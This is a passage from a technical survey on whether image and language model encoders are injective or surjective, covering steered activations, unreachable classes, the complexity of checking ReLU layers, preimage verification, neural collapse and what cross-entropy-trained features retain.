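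*Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) studies the same problem in language models. Steering adds a fixed vector to a model's internal activations to change its behaviour. The paper proves that activations steered with a random vector almost surely don't match those produced by any prompt. There are only finitely many prompts of limited length, so they produce finitely many activations, and a random shift has zero probability of landing on one of them. Steering vectors are usually the difference between the model's average activations on two sets of prompts, and the proof extends to these vectors when each set has at least two prompts. Even a vector designed to force a match at one token almost surely fails to match at the next.

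They then tried to recover prompts from the activations of three small language models, testing every word piece in the vocabulary at each position. The search recovered the prompts from unedited activations, but with steered activations it found no match even at the first position, for any model or prompt. When they picked the closest word piece at each position instead, they mostly got the original prompt back. The search considered only prompts of the original length. They also tried longer prompts containing worked examples, but these moved the activations further from the steered ones.

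The proof does not carry over to images in the pixel cube, because if J has rank d at an image, every sufficiently small edit to that image's features stays in the encoder's range. The finite-set argument applies to 8-bit images, where a random edit almost surely misses every reachable vector. But there are so many 8-bit images that one may still have features extremely close to the edited vector, so for image files it makes more sense to ask whether any image approximately matches it. Mishra and colleagues leave approximate matches to future work.

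To find out whether an edited vector t corresponds to an image, a researcher could proceed as follows:

1. Check the conditions that the architecture imposes, such as non-negative features or the ellipsoid. If t violates one of them, no image produces it.
2. Starting from several different images, adjust the pixels within the cube to make ‖f(x) − t‖ as small as possible.
3. Repeat the search with the features of real photographs as targets, at similar distances from the starting images. These targets are certainly reachable, so the remaining error shows how well the search works.
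4. Compare the errors. If the error for t is much larger, t is probably outside the range.

A close match shows that some image has nearly the edited features. A failed search is weaker evidence that no image does, because the optimiser may have got stuck. A successful search may still produce an image that looks like noise. Yousefzadeh's experiments and the LOTS method, which accepts any target vector, cover step 2 for images. Mishra and colleagues' comparison of steered with unedited activations also includes the control in step 3.

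### Classes that no image can be assigned to

Some unreachable feature vectors would not matter if every class still had images assigned to it. But a linear head can make a class impossible to predict, whatever the encoder does. Take a head with two features and four classes, whose logits are

2z₁, −z₁ + 2z₂, −z₁ − 2z₂ and 0

The first three always add up to zero, so the largest of them is never negative. The fourth class can tie with the others at z = (0, 0), but it can never rank above all of them.

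*Low-Rank Softmax Can Have Unargmaxable Classes in Theory but Rarely in Practice* (Grivas, Bogoychev and Lopez, 2022) explains when a class can never win. If the head adds no constants, this happens when the class's row of weights is a weighted average of other rows, because its logit is then the same average of their logits and cannot exceed the largest of them. In the example, the fourth row is the average of the other three.

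Adding constants to the logits can allow such a class to win. If the fourth logit is 1 instead of 0, the class wins inside a triangle with corners at (0.5, 0.75), (0.5, −0.75) and (−1, 0). No point in this triangle is more than 1 from the origin, so the classifier would still never predict the class if all the encoder's feature vectors were longer than 1. This could matter for vision transformers, because LayerNorm keeps a token's features at a nearly fixed distance from the ellipsoid's centre, measured after dividing out the scales.

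With c classes and weights in general position, the head can produce every ranking of the classes if there are at least c − 1 features. With fewer features, some rankings are impossible, though every class may still be able to rank first. For example, four classes and two features allow only 12 of the 24 rankings. ViT-B/16 has 768 features for 1,000 classes, so its head cannot produce every ranking. ResNet-50 has 2,048 features, so its head alone does not rule out any ranking if the head's rows are linearly independent.

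The limits on the features can still prevent a class from ever being predicted, even when the rows of the weight matrix are linearly independent. Suppose two classes have the logits z₁ + 2z₂ and 2z₁ + 3z₂. The first logit is larger only if z₁ + z₂ is negative, which is impossible because ReLU features are never negative.

Grivas and colleagues test each class by using a linear program to find a feature vector that gives it the highest logit. Because this is slow, they first try a faster search, which starts from the class's own row of weights and repeatedly reflects the vector across the boundary between that class and whichever class currently has the highest logit. They applied the tests to 7 language models and 143 translation models, where each class is a word or word piece. Only 13 models, all translation models with 512 features, had classes that could never have the highest logit.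 Most of the affected word pieces were rare or garbled.

They did not test image classifiers, but their results for random heads suggest that image classifiers are unlikely to have impossible classes. With 10,000 classes and random weights, they expect no impossible classes with more than about 30 features. Training can produce worse arrangements than chance, as it did in the 13 translation models.

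The easiest way to show that a class is reachable is to find a validation photograph that the image classifier assigns to it. For any remaining classes, the linear program can include the condition that no feature is negative. If the program has no solution, the classifier cannot assign any image to that class. If it has one, a researcher still has to search for an image whose feature vector gives that class the highest score.

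## Why injectivity and surjectivity are hard to check for a trained network

Two different images with exactly the same features prove that an encoder is not injective, and anyone can confirm this by running the encoder on both. Failing to find such a pair does not prove that the encoder is injective, because an untested pair might still collide. Surjectivity is even harder to check, because proving it requires an image for every vector in the target set, and refuting it requires a proof that some vector has no image. Finding an image that produces a given vector shows that the vector is in the encoder's range, but a failed search does not show that it is outside the range.

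The trained weights matter only where the Borsuk-Ulam theorem does not already rule out injectivity, as with early layers, a transformer's patch tokens before the final LayerNorm, or a smaller set of images such as photographs. Some of these cases are easy to check, but ReLU makes the problem much harder. For the patch embedding of ViT-B/16, which has no ReLU, a computer only has to test whether one matrix is singular, which is almost instant.

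### Counting patterns of active units

A ReLU layer is injective on all real inputs exactly when its active rows span the input space at every point. Only finitely many patterns of active and inactive units occur, so it is enough to check each one.

Haider and colleagues give an example with two inputs and three units, whose rows point to the corners of an equilateral triangle:

(0, 1), (−√3/2, −1/2) and (√3/2, −1/2)

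Without biases, each unit switches on or off along a line through the origin. The three lines cut the plane into six sectors, so only six of the 2³ = 8 on/off patterns occur. The sectors alternate between one active unit and two. Where only one unit is active, its weight row cannot span the plane, so the layer is not injective. For example, (0.1, 1) and (−0.1, 1) both give (1, 0, 0).

Adding 1/2 to each sum moves the lines away from the origin, so they cut the plane into seven regions. All three units are active in the triangle between the lines, two are active in each region along a side, and only one is active in each region beyond a corner. The corners lie on the circle of radius 1, so the disc inside that circle does not overlap the regions with one active unit. The layer is therefore injective on the disc but not on the whole plane.

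Seven regions are easy to check by hand, but 20 inputs and 40 units in general position give about 619 billion.

### How hard it is to decide injectivity

*Complexity of Deciding Injectivity and Surjectivity of ReLU Neural Networks* (Froese, Grillo and Skutella, 2024) studies how hard it is to decide whether a single ReLU layer with d inputs and m units is injective on all lists of d real numbers, given its weights and constants. It proves that this problem is coNP-complete. A problem is in coNP if every "no" answer has a short certificate that a computer can check quickly. Here the certificate is a pattern of active units whose rows do not span the input space. "Complete" means that a fast algorithm for this problem would give fast algorithms for every problem in coNP, and most computer scientists believe that no such algorithm exists.

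The proof turns a graph, a set of points joined by arrows, into a layer. Each input assigns a number to every point except one, which is fixed at 0. Each arrow becomes a unit that outputs how much the number at its start exceeds the number at its end, or 0 if it does not. An arrow is active when its output is positive, and that output is the difference between the two numbers it joins. The active arrows therefore determine every number only if they connect every point to the fixed one. The layer fails to be injective exactly when some ordering of the points by their numbers leaves them not all connected by active arrows, and deciding whether such an ordering exists is NP-hard. Each unit in these layers has at most two nonzero weights, so even very sparse layers can be hard to check.

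Froese and colleagues set all constants to zero, citing the rule of Puthawala and colleagues, which is sufficient but not necessary. The hardness result still holds, because its hard cases have no constants. It also extends to the pixel cube if we choose the constants so that every unit switches at mid-grey. Scaling two colliding inputs towards mid-grey then keeps their outputs equal and eventually brings both into the cube.

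The problem is manageable when the layer has few inputs. For a layer with d inputs and m units, the number of steps needed to check every activation pattern grows like 2^m or m^d, whichever is smaller. Froese and colleagues found an algorithm that needs about (d + 1)^d steps. It searches for a region where the active units' weight rows do not span the input space. At each stage, it finds a set of at most d + 1 units such that at least one is active at every point in the remaining region, then tries each in turn. Each choice adds a row that is linearly independent of the earlier ones, so each branch has at most d choices.

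The table compares these bounds for layers of different sizes, omitting factors that grow only as a power of the input size. The second and third rows use the sizes of the largest layers in two experiments described below.

| Layer | Inputs d | Units m | 2^m | m^d | (d + 1)^d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triangle example | 2 | 3 | 8 | 9 | 9 |
| Flower classifier | 4 | 100 | 10³⁰ | 10⁸ | 625 |
| Random layer | 30 | 150 | 10⁴⁵ | 10⁶⁵ | 10⁴⁵ |
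| ResNet-50, first convolution | 150,528 | 802,816 | 10^242,000 | 10^889,000 | 10^779,000 |

For ResNet-50's first convolution, the newer algorithm has a worse bound than checking all 2^m patterns. The layer has 5.33 units per input, and at this input size the newer algorithm has the better bound only above about 17 units per input.

These are worst-case bounds, so they do not show that any particular trained network is hard to check. For example, a layer is injective if its rows span the input space and include the negative of every row, which can be checked without a search. In another layer, the first random input tried might activate too few units for the layer to be injective. A specialised algorithm might also be able to exploit the way a convolution repeats the same filters across the image.

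Deciding injectivity for a deep ReLU network is at least as hard as for a single layer, which is a special case. Froese and colleagues leave open whether a "no" answer for a deep network always has a short certificate, but a simple argument suggests that it does. The certificate can list which units are active for each of two different inputs with the same output. Given these lists, every layer is linear plus a constant at both inputs, so linear programming can find such a pair.

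### Surjectivity and network verification

Network verification is the task of proving that every allowed input gives an acceptable output, for example that no small change to a photograph of a road sign changes its label. Froese and colleagues show that deciding surjectivity is closely related to this task. A ReLU layer on its own never outputs a negative number, so they add a linear layer with one output. A small network of this kind is

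h(x, y) = max(0, x) + max(0, y) − max(0, x + y)

Doubling both inputs doubles the output, so h is surjective onto the real numbers exactly when it takes at least one positive and one negative value. Because h is linear in each of six sectors, we only need to check its values along the six edges between them. It equals 1 at (1, −1) and (−1, 1), and 0 at (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1), so h is never negative and therefore not surjective. If we double the last term, the value at (1, 0) becomes −1 and h becomes surjective.

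Adding constants inside the units does not change whether such a network is surjective. The number of edges, however, can grow exponentially with the network's size. Finding an input with a nonzero output is easy. If that output is negative, we still need to determine whether any input gives a positive output, and ruling this out requires verifying that the output is at most zero for every input.

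Froese and colleagues prove that this surjectivity problem is NP-complete. This makes verification coNP-hard even for networks with one hidden layer and one output. The result holds for any set of allowed inputs that contains an open set, such as the pixel cube. Earlier hardness proofs needed either many outputs or many layers. For two or more outputs, they have no simple criterion for surjectivity, and they suspect that the problem is harder than any in NP.

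### Tools that give partial answers

When a search finds no input that produces an output in a given region, verification methods can sometimes prove that none exists. *PREMAP* (2024) describes a method for approximating the set of inputs that a network maps into a region of outputs defined by linear inequalities. The method computes an inner approximation, which lies inside the true set, and an outer approximation, which contains it. Both are unions of polytopes, which are shapes with flat faces. If the outer approximation is empty, no allowed input gives an output in the region.

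The method encloses the network's output between linear bounds, then splits the input set into smaller parts where the bounds are too loose. The encoder that compares the two halves of an image shows why splitting helps. Let s be the brightness of the left half minus that of the right, so s lies between −1 and 1, and the features are z₁ = max(0, s) and z₂ = max(0, −s). Straight-line upper bounds on them are

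z₁ ≤ (1 + s)/2 and z₂ ≤ (1 − s)/2

At s = 0, these bounds allow both features to be 0.5, so they do not rule out the vector (0.5, 0.5). Splitting the inputs once, at s = 0, proves that no image produces it, because z₁ is zero in one part and z₂ is zero in the other.

Computing the exact preimage is intractable in general, so PREMAP approximates it and tries to keep the difference in volume from the true set small. *Efficient Preimage Approximation for Neural Network Certification* (2025) presents an improved version, PREMAP2, which also splits the inputs and bounds each part. A large encoder may need far too many splits. The preimage of one exact feature vector can be a thin surface with no volume, so for an encoder these methods are better applied to a small box around the vector, where they provide evidence about approximate collisions.

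*Convex Geometry of ReLU-Layers, Injectivity on the Ball and Local Reconstruction* (Haider, Ehler and Balazs, 2023) gives a test for whether a single ReLU layer is injective on a ball of inputs. The test scales the rows of the weight matrix to length 1 and forms the polytope with those rows as its corners. If the origin is inside the polytope, the corners of each face span the input space, and every input points towards some face. The test then calculates how low the weighted sums for that face's corners can fall. If the layer's constants are large enough to keep the corresponding units active even then, the layer is injective on the ball. In the triangle example, the required constant is 1/2.

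In an experiment on iris-flower classifiers with 4 inputs and between 10 and 100 ReLU units, a growing share of the test's constants met their bounds during training, especially in the smaller layers. A growing share does not prove injectivity, because the test guarantees it only if every relevant constant meets its bound. A layer that fails the test may still be injective.

Finding the faces of the polytope becomes infeasible with many input dimensions, so Haider and colleagues later added a method based on random inputs. For each input, it finds the rows that respond most strongly and adjusts the bounds to keep them active. They applied it to random layers with up to 30 input dimensions and 150 units, using 500,000 random inputs for each size. A guarantee for the whole ball of inputs, which has radius 1, must allow for the gaps between samples. By the formula they cite, these gaps are about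 0.7 wide in 30 dimensions, and shrinking them to 0.1 would take more than 10³⁰ samples. They corrected for only 5% of the gap width, a factor they chose by experiment, so the results for 30 dimensions are estimates, not proofs.

For much larger networks, researchers can measure how far apart the feature vectors of a sample of inputs are. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* defines the separation margin M as the smallest distance between the vectors of any two inputs in the sample. If every vector moves by less than M/2, no two can become equal. Rounding each of d features to a grid with step δ moves a vector by at most √d δ/2, so it cannot cause a collision in the sample if

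δ < M/√d

The paper tests language models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, using a collection of 100,000 texts. No two different sampled prompts had the same vector at any layer, even after rounding to 8 bits. Rounding to 4 bits caused 1,713 colliding pairs in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, mostly in the later layers.

The rounding condition matched these results, but the paper estimates the margin from the first percentile of nearest-neighbour distances. About 1% of the prompts have a closer neighbour than that, so the estimate does not guarantee that rounding is safe for them. The same measurement would be practical for an image encoder, since ImageNet's 50,000 validation photographs form only about 1.25 billion pairs.

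### How much of a difference survives

An encoder can be injective and still map very different images to vectors closer together than rounding error. For a set S of images, a more useful quantity is the smallest ratio of feature distance to image distance:

α = smallest value of ‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ / ‖x − x′‖ over all pairs of different images x and x′ in S

If S is finite, α is zero exactly when two of its images collide. Consider a linear encoder for images with two pixel values:

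f(x, y) = (x + y, 0.001(x − y))

A map that sends two numbers to their sum and difference is injective, because the sum and difference determine both numbers.

| Pair of images | Image distance | Feature distance | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) and (1, 0) | 1 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| (0, 0) and (0, 1) | 1 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 1.414 | 0.002 | 0.0014 |

α is about 0.0014. This is also the smallest singular value of the encoder's matrix, so no other pair of images has a lower ratio of feature distance to image distance. If we round the features to two decimal places, the images (1, 0) and (0, 1) both have features (1.00, 0.00), even though their pixel values are swapped.

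If rounding moves each feature vector by at most e, two images in S with the same rounded features are at most 2e/α apart. In the example, rounding to two decimal places limits this distance to 10, which is useless because no two images in the square are more than 1.414 apart. With a rounding error of 10⁻⁷, roughly that of float32 for numbers of this size, the limit is about 0.00014. A small α therefore has the same practical effect as the unstable inverses of some invertible networks.

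α depends on the set of images. Without (0, 1), α in the example would be about 1. Adding images can lower α but never raise it, so the value from a sample is an upper bound for any larger set that contains the sample. A single pair with a tiny ratio proves a near-collision, but a high α in a sample doesn't rule out near-collisions involving other images.

*Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* reports a similar ratio for language models, with the number of differing tokens in place of image distance. This ratio tends to fall as texts get longer. The estimate uses 50,000 random pairs per layer, out of as many as 5 billion, and takes the first percentile of their ratios, so it probably misses the pairs with the lowest ratios. For image encoders, a metamer search looks for such pairs directly.

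Multiplying all features by ten multiplies α by ten without preserving any more information, so comparisons between encoders should first divide the features by their typical length. Pixel distance is also a poor measure of how different two images look. Shifting a photograph of a striped shirt by a few pixels can change many pixel values a lot, but a good classifier should give both versions similar features. A small ratio of feature distance to pixel distance is therefore desirable for that pair, though not for images of a car and a dog.

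## What training makes the features encode

The distance between two images' features depends on the encoder's training as well as its architecture. Training with cross-entropy encourages features from which a linear head can predict the label. It gives no incentive to keep detail that doesn't help with that prediction, but classifiers trained this way still keep a good deal of it.

### How cross-entropy moves the features

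Suppose an image belongs to class y, and the network gives the classes the probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on. The change to the feature vector z that lowers the loss fastest is in the direction

w_y − (p₁w₁ + p₂w₂ + …)

where w₁, w₂, … are the rows of the head. It moves z towards the row for the correct class and away from the average of all the rows, weighted by their probabilities. The pull weakens as the correct class's probability approaches 1, but it doesn't vanish. Training therefore continues to move the features after the network has classified every training image correctly.

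The loss also favours similar features for images of the same class. For a fixed head, −log p_y is a convex function of z, so its value at the mean of several feature vectors is never higher than its average over those vectors. If features could move freely, replacing all the feature vectors of a class with their mean would lower the loss, unless the vectors differed only along directions that don't affect the probabilities, such as those in the head's null space. Weight decay may indirectly reduce variation along those directions, but cross-entropy doesn't directly penalise it.

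### Neural collapse

Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, studied what happens when training continues after the training error reaches zero. They found four trends, which they call neural collapse:

- The features of training images in one class gather around their mean.
- After subtracting the overall mean, the class means approach equal lengths and equal angles, with the angles as large as possible.
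- The rows of the head approach the directions of the class means.
- The classifier increasingly chooses whichever class has the nearest mean.

With three classes, the class means form an equilateral triangle. Measured from the overall mean and scaled to length 1, they can be written as

(1, 0), (−1/2, √3/2) and (−1/2, −√3/2)

Each pair is 120° apart, with a cosine of −1/2. For c classes, the cosine follows from the fact that the centred means add up to zero. If they all have length r and every pair has cosine q, the squared length of their sum is

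cr² + c(c − 1)r²q = 0

so q = −1/(c − 1). For 1,000 classes, the angle is only slightly more than 90°. The arrangement needs c − 1 dimensions, so ViT-B/16, with 768 features and 1,000 classes, cannot reach it exactly.

The triangle also shows why the loss keeps falling. If the rows of the head are s times the three class means, a training image at the first mean has logits s, −s/2 and −s/2, apart from a constant shared by all three. The head gives the image's class a probability of 0.909 when s is 2 and 0.995 when s is 4. Increasing s always lowers the loss, even though the prediction stays the same.

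Papyan and colleagues trained 480 convolutional networks on seven datasets, including MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and analysed the most accurate network for each combination of dataset and architecture. Variation within classes, relative to variation between class means, fell during training and kept falling well after the training error had reached roughly zero. *Trojan Cleansing with Neural Collapse* (2024) notes that this gradual process begins before the error reaches zero.

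Papyan and colleagues trained their ImageNet networks in an atypical way, using 600 images per class, less than half of those available, and no altered copies of them. ResNet-152's test accuracy fell from 65.41% when its training error first reached zero to 64.45% at the end of training. DenseNet's fell from 65.04% to 62.38%, while VGG's rose from 47.26% to 50.12%. Across all seven datasets, accuracy rose during this extra training in 18 of 21 combinations of network and dataset, and the median change was about 0.35 percentage points. These figures don't show that collapse caused the improvement.

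### Images the network has not seen

Collapse on training images doesn't imply collapse on new ones. Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran (2022), in *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, measured collapse on training and test images from five small image datasets, using several convolutional networks. They divided the average squared distance of features from their class mean by the average squared distance of the class means from the overall mean. For a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, this ratio approached zero on the training images but not on the test images. The test features did not collapse in any of their experiments, and for some networks even the training features still varied noticeably.

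When Hui and colleagues increased the CIFAR-10 training set from 12,500 to 50,000 images, variation fell on the test images but rose on the training images. They stopped training after a finite time, so the larger training sets may have needed longer to collapse. They also point out that a network trained for less than one pass over a very large dataset never fits its training set, so it doesn't show this collapse.

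Complete collapse on new images is implausible. If every new image landed on the point for its correct class, whatever the size of the training set, a network trained on ten images could classify everything as well as possible. A weaker form of collapse would let an image land on the wrong class's point, but the network would still produce only as many different feature vectors as there are classes.

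Collapsed features would be poor for other tasks. Suppose a network learns only to separate animals from objects, and each group contains five finer classes. If collapse were complete, so that all images in a group had the same features, no new head could identify the finer classes with more than 20% accuracy. Hui and colleagues tested a similar case by training networks on two broad groups and then retraining them on the finer classes. Networks with more collapse did worse after retraining. However, the encoder was retrained too, so the result shows that collapsed networks were worse starting points but doesn't directly show that their features had lost the finer classes.

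### Detail that survives

In *Cross-Entropy Is All You Need To Invert the Data Generating Process*, Reizinger, Bizeul and colleagues (2024) trained ResNet-18 networks to predict only an object's category. They then used linear decoders to predict other properties from the 512 features. The table gives the correlation between predicted and true values for some of these properties, with linear predictions from the raw pixels for comparison.

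| Dataset and property | From pixels | From features |
|---|---|---|
| dSprites, horizontal position | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| dSprites, size | 0.62 | 0.92 |
| Shapes 3D, object size | 0.21 | 0.99 |
| Shapes 3D, horizontal viewing angle | 0.04 | 0.93 |
| MPI 3D (real images), vertical position | 0.44 | 0.71 |
| Cars 3D, camera elevation | 0.15 | 0.78 |
| smallNORB, camera elevation | 0.15 | 0.79 |

The features contain information that the labels did not require. The comparison with pixels doesn't show that training put it there, because the architecture might make position and size easy to decode even with random weights. Reizinger and colleagues included untrained networks in a test on ImageNet photographs that people had marked for properties such as unusual texture, shape or brightness. Linear decoders predicted most of these properties better than chance from the features of a trained ResNet-50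 and ViT-B/16. For "darker" and "brighter", the untrained networks' features or the pixels themselves were also enough.

### How features can collapse and keep detail

Even when features vary only slightly within a class, a linear decoder can magnify that variation. Suppose an encoder has two features. The first is 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and the second is 0.01t, where t is the animal's position, spread evenly between −1 and 1. The class means are (1, 0) and (−1, 0). Hui and colleagues' ratio is about 0.00003, so the features appear to have collapsed, but multiplying the second feature by 100 still gives the exact position.

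How well the decoder can recover position depends on how the variation due to position compares with other variation in the same direction. Adding random noise with a standard deviation of 0.001 to the second feature leaves its correlation with position at about 0.99, but ten times as much noise lowers the correlation to 0.5. A measure of collapse can be close to zero in both cases.

The measure that Papyan and colleagues use can miss even large variation. It is

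trace(Σ_W Σ_B†) / c

Here Σ_W describes how features vary within classes, Σ_B describes how the class means vary, and † denotes the pseudoinverse, which works like an inverse along the directions where the means differ and gives zero along all others. In the cat and dog example, the means differ only in the first feature, so the measure is zero no matter how much the second feature varies. With 2,048 features and 1,000 classes, the means differ along at most 999 independent directions, so variation within classes along at least 1,049 others would not affect the measure.

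Collapse to a single point is a limit that training approaches, so after a finite number of steps, two training images of one class can still have slightly different features. One could test this directly by training one network past zero error and recording both the collapse ratio and the accuracy of position decoders at regular intervals.

### When a classifier recovers the factors behind an image

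Reizinger and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions, a classifier's features must contain all the factors that produced an image. These factors, called latents, might include an object's size, colour and position. Their model produces an image in three steps:

1. Pick a class c, which has its own vector v_c of length 1 in a space of d dimensions.
2. Draw a list z of d latents, also of length 1, with a probability proportional to exp(κ v_c·z). Most draws are close to v_c, and a larger κ keeps them closer.
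3. Turn z into an image x = g(z), where g never gives the same image for two different lists.

The theorem states that the features are a linear function of the latents under the following conditions. The encoder must be continuous and output d features. The encoder and head together must reach the lowest possible cross-entropy for the whole distribution of images. The differences between the class vectors must span all d dimensions, which requires at least d + 1 classes.

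The main idea of the proof is short if all classes are equally common. Cross-entropy is lowest when the network's probabilities equal the true probabilities of the classes given the image. By Bayes' rule, the logarithm of the ratio between the true probabilities of classes a and b is κ(v_a − v_b)·z. In the network, it is the difference between two logits. So for every pair of classes,

(w_a − w_b)·f(x) = κ(v_a − v_b)·z

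leaving out a scaling factor that the head can absorb. The differences between class vectors span all d dimensions, so these equations determine z from f(x) and f(x) from z. Both sides are linear, so f(x) = Az for some invertible matrix A.

"Up to a linear map" means that the features can mix the latents. If the latents are size s and position t, for example, the features might be s + t and s − t. Neither feature equals the size, but half their sum does. The theorem doesn't limit how much more strongly A weights one latent than another, so one of them could have a very small effect on the features, as position did in the cat and dog example.

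If the theorem applied to photographs, the encoder would be injective on them, since different latents would give different features. This would not contradict the Borsuk-Ulam theorem, because the images the model can produce form only a thin part of the pixel cube.

Reizinger and colleagues first tested the theorem on simulated data. The table shows R², the share of the variation in the true latents that a linear function of the features can predict. The standard setting has 5 latents, 100 classes and κ = 10, and each of the other rows differs from it in one way.

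| Setting | R² |
|---|---|
| Standard | 99.8% |
| 10 latents | 97.2% |
| 20 latents | 82.1% |
| 10 classes | 97.5% |
| Much tighter classes (κ = 50) | 65.5% |
| Latents from a normal distribution | 99.6% |
| Latents from a Laplace distribution | 85.4% |

The result is robust to some violations of the assumptions, but it already weakens at 20 latents, and photographs surely have more. It also weakens for tight classes. When classes barely overlap, nearly every image belongs to its class with near certainty, so the probabilities contain little information about where the image lies within the class.

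### Which assumptions photographs meet

| Assumption | Photographs and their classifiers |
|---|---|
| There are as many features as latents | Unknown, because nobody has a complete list of latents |
| There are more classes than latents | With 1,000 classes, the proof covers at most 999 latents, so it cannot cover all 2,048 features of ResNet-50 |
| Any list of latents can occur in any class | Mostly false, since a clear photograph of a dog could not be a lorry |
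| Every class varies equally in all directions | Unlikely, because some classes are far more varied than others |
| Different latents give different images | False for some latents, such as the rotation of a plain ball or the colour of a hidden object |
| Training reaches the lowest loss for the whole distribution | Not guaranteed, because training uses a finite set of images |

In the model, every detail is also at least partly related to the class. The differences between class vectors span every dimension, so changing any latent makes some classes more likely than others. But in dSprites, every shape appears at every position, so position carries no information about the category. The theorem therefore doesn't explain why linear decoders can read position from those features. The convolutional architecture is a likelier explanation.

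The theorem and neural collapse describe different results of training. In the theorem, the network learns the true probabilities, which are never exactly 0 or 1 because the classes overlap. Its features therefore vary within each class just as the latents do. Neural collapse occurs when a network fits the labels of a finite training set more and more closely, pushing the probability it gives each image's label towards 1. A real classifier may be somewhere between the two.

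Reizinger and colleagues accept that real images may not fit their model. For example, their model places latents on a sphere, but the space of an object's possible rotations in three dimensions has a different shape. They treat the ImageNet experiment only as supporting evidence, since the properties people labeled are probably not the true latents. They also note that Roeder, Metz and Kingma proved a related result in 2020, that different models trained to discriminate between classes learn features that are linear functions of each other. That result compares two models and doesn't require either to recover the factors behind the images.

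### Shortcuts in the features

Cross-entropy rewards the network for encoding any property that predicts the label in the training data, including ones that people didn't intend it to use. Researchers call these unintended properties shortcuts. In the Waterbirds dataset, most waterbirds appear in front of water and most landbirds in front of land, so the background predicts the label. In UrbanCars, both the background and a nearby object predict the type of car.

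A classifier that relies on a shortcut, such as the background, fails on unusual combinations of class and shortcut, such as a waterbird on land. Average accuracy hides this failure, so researchers report worst-group accuracy, which is the accuracy on the combination where the classifier does worst. *Inference Dynamics* (Wang and Lu, 2026) compared several training methods, averaging results over ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16.

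| Training | Waterbirds, average | Waterbirds, worst group | UrbanCars, average | UrbanCars, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 96.8% | 75.8% | 94.7% | 47.7% |
| Only the head retrained, on balanced data | 96.1% | 89.8% | 94.1% | 66.2% |
| Loss aimed at the worst group | 95.0% | 91.0% | 92.8% | 68.9% |

In 2022, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson proposed retraining only the head, which means training a new last layer on data in which the shortcut no longer predicts the label. This raised worst-group accuracy by 14.0 percentage points on Waterbirds and 18.5 on UrbanCars, almost as much as a loss that targets the worst group directly did.

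Since the encoder does not change, its features must already have contained information about the bird or car that the old head did not use properly. For example, suppose the first feature, z₁, is 1 for a waterbird and −1 for a landbird, and the second, z₂, is 1 for a water background and −1 for a land background. Together, these features distinguish all four combinations of bird and background. A head that predicts "waterbird" when z₁ + 2z₂ is positive gets a waterbird on land wrong, because 1 − 2 is negative, but a head that uses only z₁ gets it right.

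Retraining the head only partly fixed the problem, especially on UrbanCars, where the worst group is still almost 28 points below the average. The features may lack some of the information about those cars, or hold it in a form that a linear head cannot use. The retrained head may also still depend on the background.

Texture may be a similar case. Geirhos and colleagues reported in 2018 that convolutional networks trained on ImageNet are biased towards texture when they classify. But Reizinger and colleagues could predict labels for both unusual shape and unusual texture from the features of a trained ResNet-50. A preference for texture in the predictions therefore does not prove that the encoder has discarded shape.

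### Do classifiers keep using cues after their removal?

The full title of Wang and Lu's paper states that image classifiers "keep using visual cues after they are removed". The experiment supports a narrower claim. Wang and Lu ran each classifier on an image with a cue, such as a water background, and on a matched image without it. At one layer at a time, they replaced the activations at the cue's location in the first run with those from the second, then let the rest of the network continue. They measured

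(fall in the logit after the replacement) / (fall in the logit after removing the cue from the image)

A value near 1 means that replacing the activations works as well as removing the cue from the image, and a value near 0 means that replacing them has almost no effect.

Replacement in the early layers removed much of the cue's influence. Deeper in the network, the replacement's effect fell to a low level and stayed there in 86% to 93% of cases, depending on the dataset and network. This drop occurred at a median of 57% to 66% of the way through the network. In 80% to 89% of cases, the difference between the two runs had begun to spread beyond the cue's location before the drop.

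Wang and Lu left the cue in the input image and removed the activity at its original location, after earlier layers had already passed information about the cue to other locations. When they instead removed the cue from the image, the prediction changed, and they kept only cases in which it changed by more than a set threshold. The experiment therefore shows that information about a cue spreads through the network, not that a classifier relies on something absent from its input.

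In a vision transformer that classifies from its CLS token, replacing patch tokens after the last attention step cannot affect the prediction, because no later computation uses them. The depth at which replacing them stops affecting the prediction is more informative, and it could help someone decide where to edit a network.

Wang and Lu trained a small additional network to do this. It replaces the activations at the cue's location in a chosen layer with an estimate of what they would have been without the cue. Worst-group accuracy rose to 93.8% on Waterbirds and 77.3% on UrbanCars, better than retraining the head. Unlike retraining the head, the method needs a mask showing where the cue is in every image. Wang and Lu also report how much of the cue's influence remains, as a fraction of its influence on the original classifier. By their definition, an unmodified classifier should score exactly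 1, but their table gives 0.89 and 0.92, so the measure is hard to interpret.

### How the training objective changes the features

Self-supervised encoders learn without labels, so the head's classes cannot determine what they keep. *Understanding Geometric Representations in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers via Subspace Intervention* (Zhou, Zou and colleagues, 2026) compared how easily the distance from the camera to each part of a scene can be read from three such encoders. DINOv2 learned to match a teacher network's outputs, MAE learned to fill in hidden parts of images, and iBOT combined both. The researchers froze the encoders, took patch tokens from several layers, and trained three kinds of decoder to predict distance from them in indoor scenes. The table gives the share of predictions within a factor of 1.25 of the true distance.

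| Encoder | Linear decoder | Small nonlinear decoder, one patch at a time | Larger decoder that combines patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 91.6% | 93.3% | 94.8% |
| iBOT | 82.0% | 83.8% | 85.2% |
| MAE | 60.3% | 63.9% | 70.2% |

MAE gained the most from the larger decoder, which suggests that its information about distance is spread over several patches. Its low scores don't mean that it discarded the image, because an encoder can preserve pixels well without making classes or distances easy to decode. In the experiments of Zheng and colleagues, for example, a smaller MAE had a better rFID than a smaller DINOv2 despite its lower linear accuracy. DINOv2 also learned from far more photographs than MAE, so the training objective may not explain the whole difference.

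Zhou and colleagues then tested how many directions the linear decoders needed. They computed the singular value decomposition of each decoder's weights, kept only the part of the features along the top k directions, and ran the same decoder again. MAE reached more than 98% of its linear score with 32 directions, while DINOv2 needed at least 64. Random directions, or the features with the top directions removed, gave scores below 18%. The decoders used only a small part of the feature space, but the researchers did not train new decoders on the rest, so it could contain more information about distance.

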